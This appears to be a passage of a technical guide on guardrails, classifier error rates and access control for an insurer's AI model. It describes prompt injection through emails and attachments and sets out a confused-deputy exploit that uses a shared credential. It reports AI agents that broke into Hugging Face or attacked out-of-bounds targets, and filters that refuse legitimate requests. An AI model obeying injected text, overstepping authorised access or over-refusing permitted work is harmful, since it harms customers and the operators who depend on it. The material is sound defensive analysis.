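The insurer is in the same position because its harness calls the model through a developer interface. An employee who tries a chatbot on its maker's website may be testing protections that the insurer's assistant will not have.

### Extending the checks to tools

Filters on a model's inputs and outputs don't check what passes between an agent and its tools. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* lists four risks. The model's choice of tool and parameters goes straight to the tool, so an email could be sent without a check on its body. External data can influence the agent before a filter checks it. The agent may treat misleading content as authoritative, and in a multi-agent system one component can pass bad data to the next.

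AWS proposes three checkpoints: one before the agent starts work on a message, one before each tool call and one after each tool returns its result. Each tool can have its own filter, so a developer might use strict screening for web search results and a personal data check for a customer database. The checkpoints protect against some risks better than others. For example, a stranger's polite email saying that the insurer allows 60 days for refunds contains nothing that a filter for hate, violence or prompt attacks is meant to detect.

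AWS provides sample code as an example to build on. A firm that copied it unchanged would leave several gaps, though each is easy to fix once noticed. Before a tool call, the code checks only text parameters, so it would check the body of an email but skip a refund amount stored as a number. It checks each parameter separately, and the only part of the conversation it checks is the user's latest message. It also checks tool results under the output policies, so an operator who had enabled prompt-attack detection only for inputs would not be checking fetched emails for hidden instructions.

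Two newer features reduce the need for such code. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (AWS, June 2026) introduces an API for requesting individual checks at any step of an agent's work. The API checks for harmful content, personal data and three kinds of prompt attack, and returns scores without blocking anything, so the harness has to act on them. Foundry can scan user input, tool calls, tool responses and final output, but the two tool scans are still in preview and work only for agents built with Microsoft's own agent service.

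All of these checks apply to content. The permission and approval rules around the tool determine whether this customer may have a refund and whether a person should approve it first.

### Filters for the insurer

A reasonable configuration for the insurer puts different filters at four points.

| Point | Filters | If a filter objects |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Content filter at its most sensitive setting, then a policy-reading model for whatever it flags | Refuse and explain |
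| Incoming email or attachment | Prompt-attack detection before the assistant reads it | Hold for an employee |
| Email the assistant wants to send | Policy-reading model; personal-data detection | Cancel the tool call |
| Reply to the customer | Policy-reading model; grounding check at 0.7; formal check on refund rules | Rewrite once, then pass to an employee |

The first row needs two stages because an insurer's customers often write about violence. "The van hit my daughter and there was blood everywhere" is an ordinary claim, and a sensitive violence filter that blocked messages outright would turn people away when they most need help. So the content filter runs in detect mode and only selects messages for the second model. All four checks finish before the assistant goes on to its next step, which slows its replies.

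The second model needs a policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends headings and clear categories, like those in a guide for human moderators, over an essay. The insurer's rule on intimidation might read:

- **Forbidden:** writing, improving or sending a message meant to frighten a witness, another claimant or an employee.
- **Example of a violation:** "Tell him I know where his children go to school."
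- **Allowed:** reporting a threat the customer has received; asking a witness for a statement; firm complaints about delay.

The customer who wants the threatening letter writes, "Write to Daniel Hale, the witness in my claim, and make him understand what happens to people who lie in court." The word filter finds no match. If the content filter classifies the message as misconduct with low confidence, the message would pass at medium strength, but at high strength it would go to the policy-reading model, which has been given the rule and may well refuse.

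The model could also interpret the request as asking for a firm but lawful letter about perjury. In that case, the draft is better evidence than the request. If the assistant shows the draft to the customer, the output filter checks it. If the assistant emails it to Hale, only the filter on outgoing email can check it before it reaches him.

The customer might instead ask for an ordinary letter and then write, "Make it scarier." That second message means little on its own, so the filter should receive the whole conversation. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard to classify full chats as well as single messages.

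A customer who paid twice on 1 June asks for a refund on 16 July, 45 days later. The assistant misstates the refund rule in its draft reply: "You have 60 days, so you can still claim." The draft contains nothing that a content filter would block. A pattern that blocked the phrase "60 days" would catch the error, but it would also block every correct sentence about some other 60-day deadline.

The grounding check compares the draft with the policy passage, which allows 30 days from payment. It should score the draft well below 0.7, the figure AWS suggests as a starting point for conversational uses, and Bedrock would block the reply. The formal check can also show why the draft is wrong. If the insurer's rules have one variable for the days since payment and another for whether a refund is still available, the draft sets them to 45 and "yes", which contradicts the 30-day rule.

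Automated Reasoning only reports this contradiction, so the harness has to act on it. AWS recommends returning the finding to the model, having it rewrite the answer and checking the new version. If the wording is too ambiguous to translate into logic, the harness should ask the customer to clarify. In this case, the rewritten answer would tell her that the period ended on 1 July.

Both checks depend on having the right policy. If the search returned a superseded document that allowed 60 days, the grounding check would approve the false answer and might reject a true one. If the formal check's rules came from the same document, it would prove the same false answer valid. The formal check also accepts the dates in the text it receives, so a customer who misremembers when she paid could get an answer that is logically valid but wrong. The insurer needs somebody to remove old policies from the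 search, and its harness should take payment dates from the records instead of the conversation.

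## Measuring what the filters catch and miss

The filters proposed for the insurer will sometimes stop a customer with an ordinary claim or let a threat through. The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless items that a filter flags, and the **false negative rate** is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Employees who handle the flags also need to know the filter's **precision**, the share of its flags that are correct.

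Suppose a filter catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. In a month, it would catch 475 of the insurer's 500 harmful requests and miss 25. It would also flag 1,990 of the 99,500 harmless requests.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{475}{475 + 1{,}990} \approx 0.19$$

About four flags in five therefore fall on customers who did nothing wrong. The filter isn't especially bad, but harmful requests are so rare that 2 per cent of the harmless ones outnumber them. If $h$ is the harmful share of all requests, $m$ the false negative rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

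$$\text{precision} = \frac{(1-m)\,h}{(1-m)\,h + f\,(1-h)}$$

If $h$ were one half, the same filter would have a precision of 98 per cent. On the insurer's traffic, a filter that catches 475 harmful requests must have a false positive rate below 0.5 per cent for at least half of the requests it flags to be harmful.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. This filter classifies 98 per cent of requests correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.5 per cent.

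### Moving the threshold

The table uses invented but plausible rates for one filter at three thresholds, and assumes that an employee spends three minutes on each flag.

| Setting | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Staff hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (misses 1%, wrongly flags 8%) | 495 | 5 | 7,960 | 6% | 423 |
| Middle (misses 5%, wrongly flags 2%) | 475 | 25 | 1,990 | 19% | 123 |
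| Loose (misses 20%, wrongly flags 0.2%) | 400 | 100 | 199 | 67% | 30 |

Moving from the loose setting to the middle one adds about 24 false alarms for each additional harmful request caught, and moving from middle to strict adds almost 300. The 7,960 false alarms are a minor problem if a flag only sends the message to a second model, but they are probably intolerable if it means refusing the customer.

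When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately sent almost all biology queries to a weaker model, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It included a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless, because one person succeeding in building a biological weapon could be catastrophic. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average across all subjects.

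In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. Biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85 per cent in testing. Anthropic says the new filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. But without miss rates from before and after the change, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from greater accuracy rather than a looser boundary. For cybersecurity, Anthropic later widened the margin in Fable 5.1 because the model's abilities had grown.

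### Public tests and live traffic

The insurer can't fill in such a table until somebody decides which requests were harmful. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about five harmful ones, far too few to estimate the false negative rate. Sampling only requests the filter passed would be even less productive, since only one in 3,900 of those is harmful. The insurer would do better to estimate the false positive rate from ordinary traffic and the false negative rate from a separate collection of known harmful examples. Checking a sample of flagged requests gives the precision directly.

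Many firms rely on public tests instead. The benchmark *TRACE*, from August 2026, ran 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, covering nine categories of risk. Four reasoning models answered the prompts, which gave the researchers 5,000 sets of prompt, working notes and final answer to check. They scored the guard models by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of harmful items caught:

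$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The 18 models averaged 75.75 per cent on prompts, 70.53 on final answers and 66.31 on the notes. The notes may be harder because a model can work through a forbidden method in them and then refuse in its answer. An operator who stores or displays those notes should expect a filter to make more errors on them than on prompts.

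| Best-balanced guard model | Judging | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | Prompts | 9.58% | 9.11% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Notes | 13.65% | 15.77% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Answers | 10.60% | 14.76% |

PolyGuard-8B's F1 on prompts was 91 per cent. With the same miss and false-alarm rates on the insurer's traffic, it would catch 452 harmful requests and raise about 9,060 false alarms. Its precision would be under 5 per cent and its F1 about 9 per cent. The F1 would fall because 57 per cent of the benchmark's prompts are unsafe, compared with 0.5 per cent of the insurer's requests. A buyer should therefore ask for both error rates and work out the precision on its own traffic.

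Other models each erred mostly in one direction. The ShieldGemma models blocked much safe text, while gpt-oss-safeguard missed much more than it wrongly blocked. Models that produced explanations for their verdicts were also poor at identifying the offending words. The best overlap with the evidence marked in the benchmark was about 15 per cent, so an employee reviewing a flag would get little help from the explanation.

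The benchmark's labels have limits too. Three language models voted on whether each text was safe, and people relabelled only the cases where the models quoted no checkable evidence. The prompts came from one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary conversations. Those two kinds of prompt may be easier to tell apart than a threat and a customer's report of one.

A guard model's results can change sharply with the test. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 88 per cent on the benchmark's prompts. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran it on 13 public datasets, where it missed 46 per cent of the items it should have flagged and had a false positive rate of 7 per cent. gpt-oss-safeguard missed 49 per cent and IBM's Granite Guardian 59 per cent. Several of those datasets test injected instructions, which probably explains part of the difference from the benchmark, but the insurer's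 assistant faces such instructions too.

Privacy rules may also stop staff from reading customers' messages to check a filter's decisions. Faulkner and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, had another model predict whether each decision was right. Given instructions and ten labelled examples from other datasets, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 84 per cent of Granite Guardian's decisions as right or wrong, compared with 58 per cent for assuming that every decision was right. For Qwen3Guard, the method beat that assumption on only six of the 13 datasets. It could help the insurer choose which decisions to investigate, but its results are too uneven for it to replace labelled examples.

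### Filters for a narrow harm

Some of the lowest published error rates come from filters with very narrow targets. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic developed to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic started with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

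A language model writes questions and answers in each category. Software then paraphrases and translates them, and another model adds attempts to get past the safeguards. The researchers train the classifiers on this material together with a stock of harmless text. When the rules change, they can generate new examples without waiting for real cases. Examples from the permitted categories train the classifiers on what not to block, which limits needless refusals.

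One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, and it can stop the answer midway. The system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on traffic from Anthropic's chat service and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

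The successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, reduces the cost by reusing work the model has already done. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that reads those numbers, so it needs almost no extra computation. The probe watches every conversation and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores:

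$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The second classifier evaluates the answer together with the question. "Use twice as much and keep it cold" could come from a cake recipe or from instructions for something dangerous, and it is impossible to tell which without the question. In Anthropic's tests, evaluating the two together roughly halved the rate of serious failures under deliberate attempts at evasion, though Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust.

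| Anthropic's system | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1 per cent in computation and refuses 0.05 per cent of queries, which it describes as an 87 per cent drop from the original 0.38 per cent. The paper's table shows a smaller drop, because the earlier system refused 0.073 per cent when the researchers measured it for the comparison. The two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one, so the main gain of the last step was less computation. The 0.05 per cent also includes any harmful queries the system rightly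 flagged, so it wrongly refused at most that share of traffic.

At that rate, the system would refuse about 50 of the insurer's 100,000 requests. But it wouldn't screen for the insurer's problems, such as threats to witnesses or requests for other people's files. A low false positive rate is also easier to achieve for instructions for making a nerve agent than for an insurer's accident and crime claims, because few ordinary conversations resemble such instructions.

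### Keeping an old filter after a model update

A probe reads the internals of one model, and suppliers replace their models often. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens when an operator changes the model but keeps the probe. They trained probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts. Then they swapped in a later version of the model and ran the unchanged probes on prompts not used in training.

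Across 18 comparisons covering 16 updates of public models, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten, fell to half or less in one and stayed between those limits in seven. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, which would give the insurer about 15,000 false alarms a month instead of 1,000. In the one comparison where the rate fell sharply, the filter had become too lenient, and the share of harmful prompts it caught dropped from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent.

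AUROC, a common quality check, would not have revealed any of this. It measures how often a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it never moved by more than 0.0058 in these 18 comparisons. If an update adds 2 to every score, the order of the prompts and the AUROC stay the same, but many harmless prompts now score above the old threshold.

The repair is fairly easy. The operator keeps 1,000 harmless prompts, scores them again after each update and moves the threshold until it flags 1 per cent of them. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this, the false positive rate returned on average to within 4 per cent of its target. Detection did not always recover. In one case the probe caught 39.6 per cent of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1 per cent after the repair. The stored prompts also have to resemble the operator's real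 traffic, and outsiders should not be able to alter them.

It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. Eight of the nine comparisons in the first phase went badly, but most of those updates turned a raw model into one that follows instructions, which is a bigger change than most operators will face. In the second phase, which used later versions and further training of models that mostly followed instructions already, three of nine went badly. The two phases also fed text to the models differently, so the kind of update may not explain the gap. All the models were public and had at most 9 billion parameters, and a filter became too lenient in only one comparison.

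A separate guard model doesn't have this weakness. It reads only text, so it gives the same message the same score whichever model it protects. But a new model may write differently, so the insurer should still recheck the filter on that model's replies after an update.

### Languages other than English

An average error rate can also hide a group of customers whom a filter serves badly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) compares five open filters in eleven languages, using hateful statements without slurs or swearing and harmless statements that share words with hateful ones, such as a sentence quoting an insult to condemn it. The table shows results for two of the filters in four of the languages.

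| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: hate missed | Harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| German | 15.9% | 31.0% | 5.5% | 65.4% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

These cases are hard by design, and the two models' makers built them for a different task, judging requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. The rates would be lower on ordinary messages. The differences between languages are still too large to be due to chance, given about 140 hateful statements per language.

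Smaller gaps between languages are more likely to be due to chance. In a simulation from the same paper, a filter with a true error rate of 10 per cent in each of ten languages still showed a gap of about nine points between the best and worst languages when tested on 100 cases per language. Reliably detecting one language with an error rate ten points higher takes about 200 cases per language.

Other evidence is more encouraging, though it concerns what models refuse to answer. Separate filters may behave differently. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeats an older test of harmful requests in ten languages on 13 recent models. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap between languages with little training text and those with plenty was within one percentage point. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable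 in English than in languages with less training text. On *TRACE*, nearly all the guard models scored higher in Chinese than in English. The safest course for the insurer is to test its filters in the languages and scripts its customers use.

### The time a check takes

A filter also adds delay if customers have to wait for it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter whose only output is "allow" or "block". Excluding network time, its median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90 per cent of checks finished within about 61. It is this fast partly because it rejects any prompt longer than 4,096 tokens without checking it, which affected 2.1 per cent of real traffic. At that rate, the insurer would turn away about 2,100 requests a month because of their length, more than the 1,990 false alarms in the first example.

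A filter's slowest checks can matter more than its typical one. In one version of the fast filter in *Reflex-Guard* (2026), the median check took 41 milliseconds, but the slowest 1 per cent took at least 326.

In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a model that argues both for and against a text being safe took 0.664 seconds per item, ten times as long as a version without reasoning. A request that passed such a model at all four of the insurer's checkpoints would wait about 2.7 seconds. For agents, the delay may be small compared with the time the task itself takes. The guard model in *StepGuard* (2026) took 0.6 seconds to inspect each tool call and added 2.5 seconds to an average task, about 7 per cent of the total time. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that checks that consult large language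 models were the slowest in simulated household robots, while trained classifiers added a modest delay and pure rules added almost no delay.

### Judging from the text alone

Better examples, clearer policies and retraining can reduce many of these errors, but others would remain even if the filter interpreted every sentence correctly. Suppose 1,000 people send the insurer the same words, "Please send me the claims history for my household", and 30 of them have no right to it. The filter gives every message the same score, so at any threshold it either blocks them all, including 970 legitimate requests, or passes them all, including the 30 it should block. If a share $q$ of identical texts is harmful, any rule that treats identical texts alike misclassifies at least a share of them equal to the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$.

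*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* gives a starker example. The message "Don't tell your mum about our chats" may come from an unknown adult writing to a 13-year-old, or from the child's older brother planning a surprise present.

The insurer's filter often lacks information about **authority**. A woman who asks for her former husband's record may or may not hold a power of attorney. Refund decisions depend on **earlier steps**, and a filter that checks one tool call at a time cannot count refunds. Other decisions depend on **facts outside the context**, such as whether the customer paid twice or whether the policy passage given to the filter is still in force.

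**Legal effect** is separate from tone and accuracy. An insurer's assistant might write, "We accept your claim and will pay for the repairs." That reply is polite and may be true, but whether it commits the insurer to paying can depend on the policy's terms, whether the assistant had authority to make the promise, and the applicable law.

Supporters of filters can reply that a filter doesn't have to judge a sentence in isolation. Anthropic's newer classifier improved by reading the question along with the answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the company's checks now cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory. For its Opus models, Anthropic is also factoring in "a range of account trust signals" to reduce false positives. The insurer could give its filter the customer's payment history, which would help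 it distinguish the third refund from the first.

The reply is right about much of this, particularly earlier steps. But the extra context has to come from a reliable source. Anyone can type "I am her solicitor", so the insurer needs a login or a verified document to establish who is asking. Once its systems hold that fact, or the number of refunds already paid, ordinary software can check it exactly and a language model adds little. More context also slows the checks and sends more private messages through the filter. The insurer's records can't settle a legal question on which two competent lawyers disagree.

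Biology has the same problem, with more at stake. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same question in the same words. Anthropic has kept its filter broad for such questions. It also runs a verification programme that lets life science professionals use several of its models with more permissive safeguards.

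## Identifying users and agents and limiting their access

When a woman asks for her former husband's record, the insurer needs a login to establish who she is (authentication) and its own records to establish what she may see (authorisation). An AI assistant complicates both steps because it opens the record for her, so the insurer has to decide whose rights the assistant is using.

### Accounts, limits and bans

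When a customer logs in with a password and a code from her phone, the harness gets her customer number from the login system instead of relying on what she types into the chat. The insurer can then require stronger checks for riskier requests. A question about what a policy covers needs no login, a request for her own claims history needs one, and a refund to a new bank account might need a fresh code. Asking for a passport every time would lead many customers to phone instead.

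Accounts also let the insurer count how many files each employee opens without an assigned case. A limit of 40 such files a day would slow a large theft and make it easier to notice, though the employee who sells jewellery owners' addresses could still sell the first 40.

A ban does little if the user can easily open another account. Someone banned from a free chatbot may need only a new email address to return. The insurer ties each account to a policy, so a banned customer can't easily come back under another name. But she may still have claims to make, so the insurer would have to pass her to its staff instead of shutting her out.

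### One model under different safeguards

AI developers also use accounts to decide how strictly to filter each customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so Anthropic can offer it to everybody. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the skills that help a security team find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it, so Anthropic blocks most cybersecurity work on its general models and checks the people who need more access.

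Anthropic began this arrangement in June 2026 with a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three cybersecurity tiers that the arrangement has had since October. Much of the work involves penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
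|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, writing attack code | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. A small testing firm without accreditation can still apply for the Red Team tier if it has been registered for at least a year, it publishes information about its services, two of its testers hold recognised certificates, and it can show a recent report, contract or client reference. Approval loosens the safeguards, but at every tier Anthropic still forbids extortion,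 denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now calls Daybreak. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differed in May. When a user asks for working attack code for a published software flaw, the default GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer alternatives, while GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the code. When the user asks to run the attack on a live target, GPT-5.5 with trusted access refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, builds the attack and uses it to break into a test server.

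In August OpenAI divided the scheme into two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for work such as penetration testing. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the company's newest security model is open only to a select group within Red, whose requests through the developer interface must by default come from approved networks.

OpenAI changes the model as well as the filters. It trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised. Checking users can't prevent an agent from going beyond those targets. OpenAI itself was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The company then built a test that surrounds a hard task with easily hacked services. According to Riley, GPT-6 Cyber attacked something out of bounds in 0.07 per cent of runs when given no safety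 instructions, compared with 5.51 per cent for its predecessor.

### What verification leaves unknown

Verifying a person's identity and skills does not show what they will do with attack code. OpenAI wrote in May that wider access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An identity check establishes only the first of these. In OpenAI's example, the request names a live target but does not show who owns it. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but that confirmation comes from the applicant. For enterprise customers, OpenAI may verify the organisation instead of each employee and rely on the employer to decide who gets access.

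Verification still makes abuse harder because it gives investigators a name and prevents someone who loses access from returning with only a new email address. Anthropic may limit or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

To see such activity, the company has to keep records, which reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic requires data retention for its cybersecurity programme, though organisations with an exemption can avoid it for internal work. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026) reported that 30-day retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would cover even customers whose earlier agreements ruled out any retention. The French trade publication LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as more surveillance in exchange for models without their filters. A tester's prompts may describe unfixed vulnerabilities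 in a client's systems, which would make stored copies valuable to attackers.

Some legitimate users also lose access. Anthropic's free users can't apply, individuals can't go beyond the Defense tier, and a skilled self-taught tester with no registered company can't apply for Red Team work. Anthropic warns even approved customers to expect the safeguards to block some permitted work. Users without approval depend on better general filters. Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

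Both companies limit how approved customers can pass on their access. OpenAI tells them not to enable Daybreak in customer-facing applications. Anthropic lets a security firm with separate approval deliver finished work that the firm's own staff have reviewed, but it doesn't yet accept applications for products in which the firm's customers can prompt the model. Without such rules, an unverified person could get restricted help by asking a verified firm's chatbot for it.

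### The confused deputy

The insurer's assistant can become a **confused deputy**, a program with valid access that someone tricks into using that access on their behalf. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 after an incident with a compiler, a program that turns code into software a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission told it to save its output to the company's billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

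With the insurer's assistant, it could happen like this:

1. The insurer gives the assistant one credential that can read all 400,000 customers' records.
2. Customer 20417 logs in as herself and asks for the claims history of customer 20418, her former husband. She says he has agreed.
3. The model accepts this and writes a tool call for record 20418.
4. The harness runs the call with the assistant's credential.
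5. The records database confirms that the credential is valid and that it covers record 20418, so it returns the record.
6. The assistant shows the record to customer 20417.

The login and the database rules worked correctly, and nobody stole or forged anything, but the call didn't identify the person for whom the assistant made the request. An attacker who has no account with the insurer can exploit the same credential by hiding instructions in an email attachment.

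An instruction to discuss only the customer's own record makes step 3 less likely, but the insurer can't count on the model to follow it. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, propose testing agents more strictly by assuming that an attacker controls everything the model writes and asking what the surrounding system would still allow. The insurer's system would let the attacker read all 400,000 records.

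### Credentials that name a customer

A **delegated credential** is a token that lets an agent act for a particular person within stated limits. When customer 20417 logs in, the insurer's login system could issue a token that lets the assistant read only record 20417 on her behalf for five minutes. The database would then refuse a request for record 20418, whatever the model wrote. If the former husband had registered a power of attorney naming her, the login system could add his record to the token.

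The customer number in the token has to come from the login. If the model could fill it in, anyone who could get the model to request record 20418 could also get it to name customer 20418 as the person it was acting for. An email from a stranger isn't tied to a login, so the assistant should read it with a token that gives no access to any customer's record.

| | Shared credential | Delegated credential |
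|---|---|---|
| Records within reach | 400,000 | 1 |
| She asks for her former husband's record | The database returns it if the model asks | The database refuses unless the insurer has registered her authority |
| Entry in the log | The assistant read 20418 | The assistant, acting for 20417, tried to read 20418 |
| Stopping one misused session | Cancel the key, which stops the assistant for everybody | Cancel one token |

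The insurer could also limit the assistant to one record by letting it use the customer's login session. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the identity standards body OpenID Foundation, argues against such impersonation. The agent's actions would look the same as the customer's in the log, so nobody could tell afterwards which of them had requested a refund. The paper recommends that an agent have its own identity and prove whom it is acting for.

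South also identifies cases that existing standards handle badly. An agent in a group chat may serve several people with different rights, and no widely used protocol supports that. An agent that directly operates a screen bypasses the controls on tool calls. If the insurer let such an agent use an employee's browser, the agent could open anything her session could access.

A delegated credential limits what the assistant can reach, but it doesn't ensure that the assistant uses its access well. If the assistant reads an attacker's email while it holds a customer's token, the email could still direct it to send her own record to the wrong address. The assistant could also refund the same payment repeatedly with a token that permits refunds, unless the insurer adds rules on sequences of actions. The document search needs its own permissions, or it could return passages that the database would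 withhold.

### Narrowing access at each handover

Suppose the insurer splits the assistant into a main agent, a second agent that reads records and a third that pays refunds. If the main agent passes its own token to both, an attacker who hijacks the reading agent can use that token to pay refunds. The main agent should instead give the reading agent permission only to read record 20417, and the refund agent permission only to repay one $140 charge.

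A token design from 2014 called macaroons makes this narrowing hard to undo. The service that issues tokens keeps a secret key $K$. It uses HMAC, a function that combines a key with a text to produce a short code, and that nobody can practically run backwards:

$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, \text{token identifier}), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

Each $c_i$ is a restriction, such as "read only" or "expires at 14:05". The token contains its identifier, the list of restrictions and only the latest code. An agent can add a restriction by computing the next code from the one it holds. Removing the last restriction would require the previous code, which the token doesn't contain. Anyone who knows $K$ can check a token by recomputing the whole chain of codes.

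Someone still has to decide how narrow each token should be. Asking the user each time works poorly because, South warns, people who face thousands of approval requests will start approving them by reflex. South also notes that fixing a flexible agent's permissions in advance conflicts with least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its present task needs. The insurer can set limits more easily because most of its requests are of a few known kinds. A question about a double payment can automatically produce a token for that customer's payments and one refund. The operator of a general-purpose assistant that plans its own work has much less basis for predicting what access each task will need.

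### Agent frameworks and the MCP rules

Many developers build agents with ready-made frameworks, so the frameworks' default settings matter. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three of them (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) along with the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools and data. They asked whether the defaults protect against four threats:

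- a confused deputy;
- a thief who uses a stolen token elsewhere;
- injected text that leads an agent to use permissions its task doesn't require;
- a hijacked sub-agent, meaning an agent to which another agent has handed part of its task.

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen did not protect against any of these threats by default. MCP gave partial protection against stolen tokens and none against the other threats. The evidence varies in strength, because Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a scripted stand-in for the model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the MCP specification. They acknowledge that none of the frameworks claims to be an authorisation system. A developer can build a safe agent with any of them, but has to add the access controls.

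To show what those controls could do, they built a "broker", a small program through which every tool call must pass. Without using a language model, it checks that the token's signature is valid, that no one has revoked the token, that the caller is the program that received it, and that the token's restrictions allow the action. In a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions, they generated 2,000 random scenarios in which an attacker takes over a sub-agent. The sub-agent could carry out all 8,100 actions with a shared token, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker.

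The 1.5 is the average size of the tasks that Dantuluri and Sundi gave their sub-agents. In an environment ten times as large, the gap would look ten times as large with the same broker. They make a similar point, and put more weight on the finding that a hijacked agent's reach depends on its task and not on the size of the system. That should also hold for the insurer, provided it can define its tasks as narrowly as those in the simulation.

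The other results are also weaker than they look. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, but these were random guesses, which nobody would expect to get past a sound signature check. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second on a laptop, but that excludes the network delay a separate service would add. Dantuluri and Sundi haven't yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, but they cite an independent audit that reached the same conclusion about LangGraph's defaults.

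The first version of MCP had no authentication. The current rules, dated 28 July 2026, build on OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving one program limited access to another without sharing a password. Each token must name the server for which it is valid, so a token that the assistant uses to search policy documents won't work on the server that pays refunds. MCP uses short-lived tokens, which the server checks outside the model. However, the rules don't require an agent to narrow its access when it hands work to another agent, and they don't provide a full record of the chain of agents behind a request. These ratings involve judgement, and the paper's two tables disagree about MCP on three of eight requirements, including revocation.

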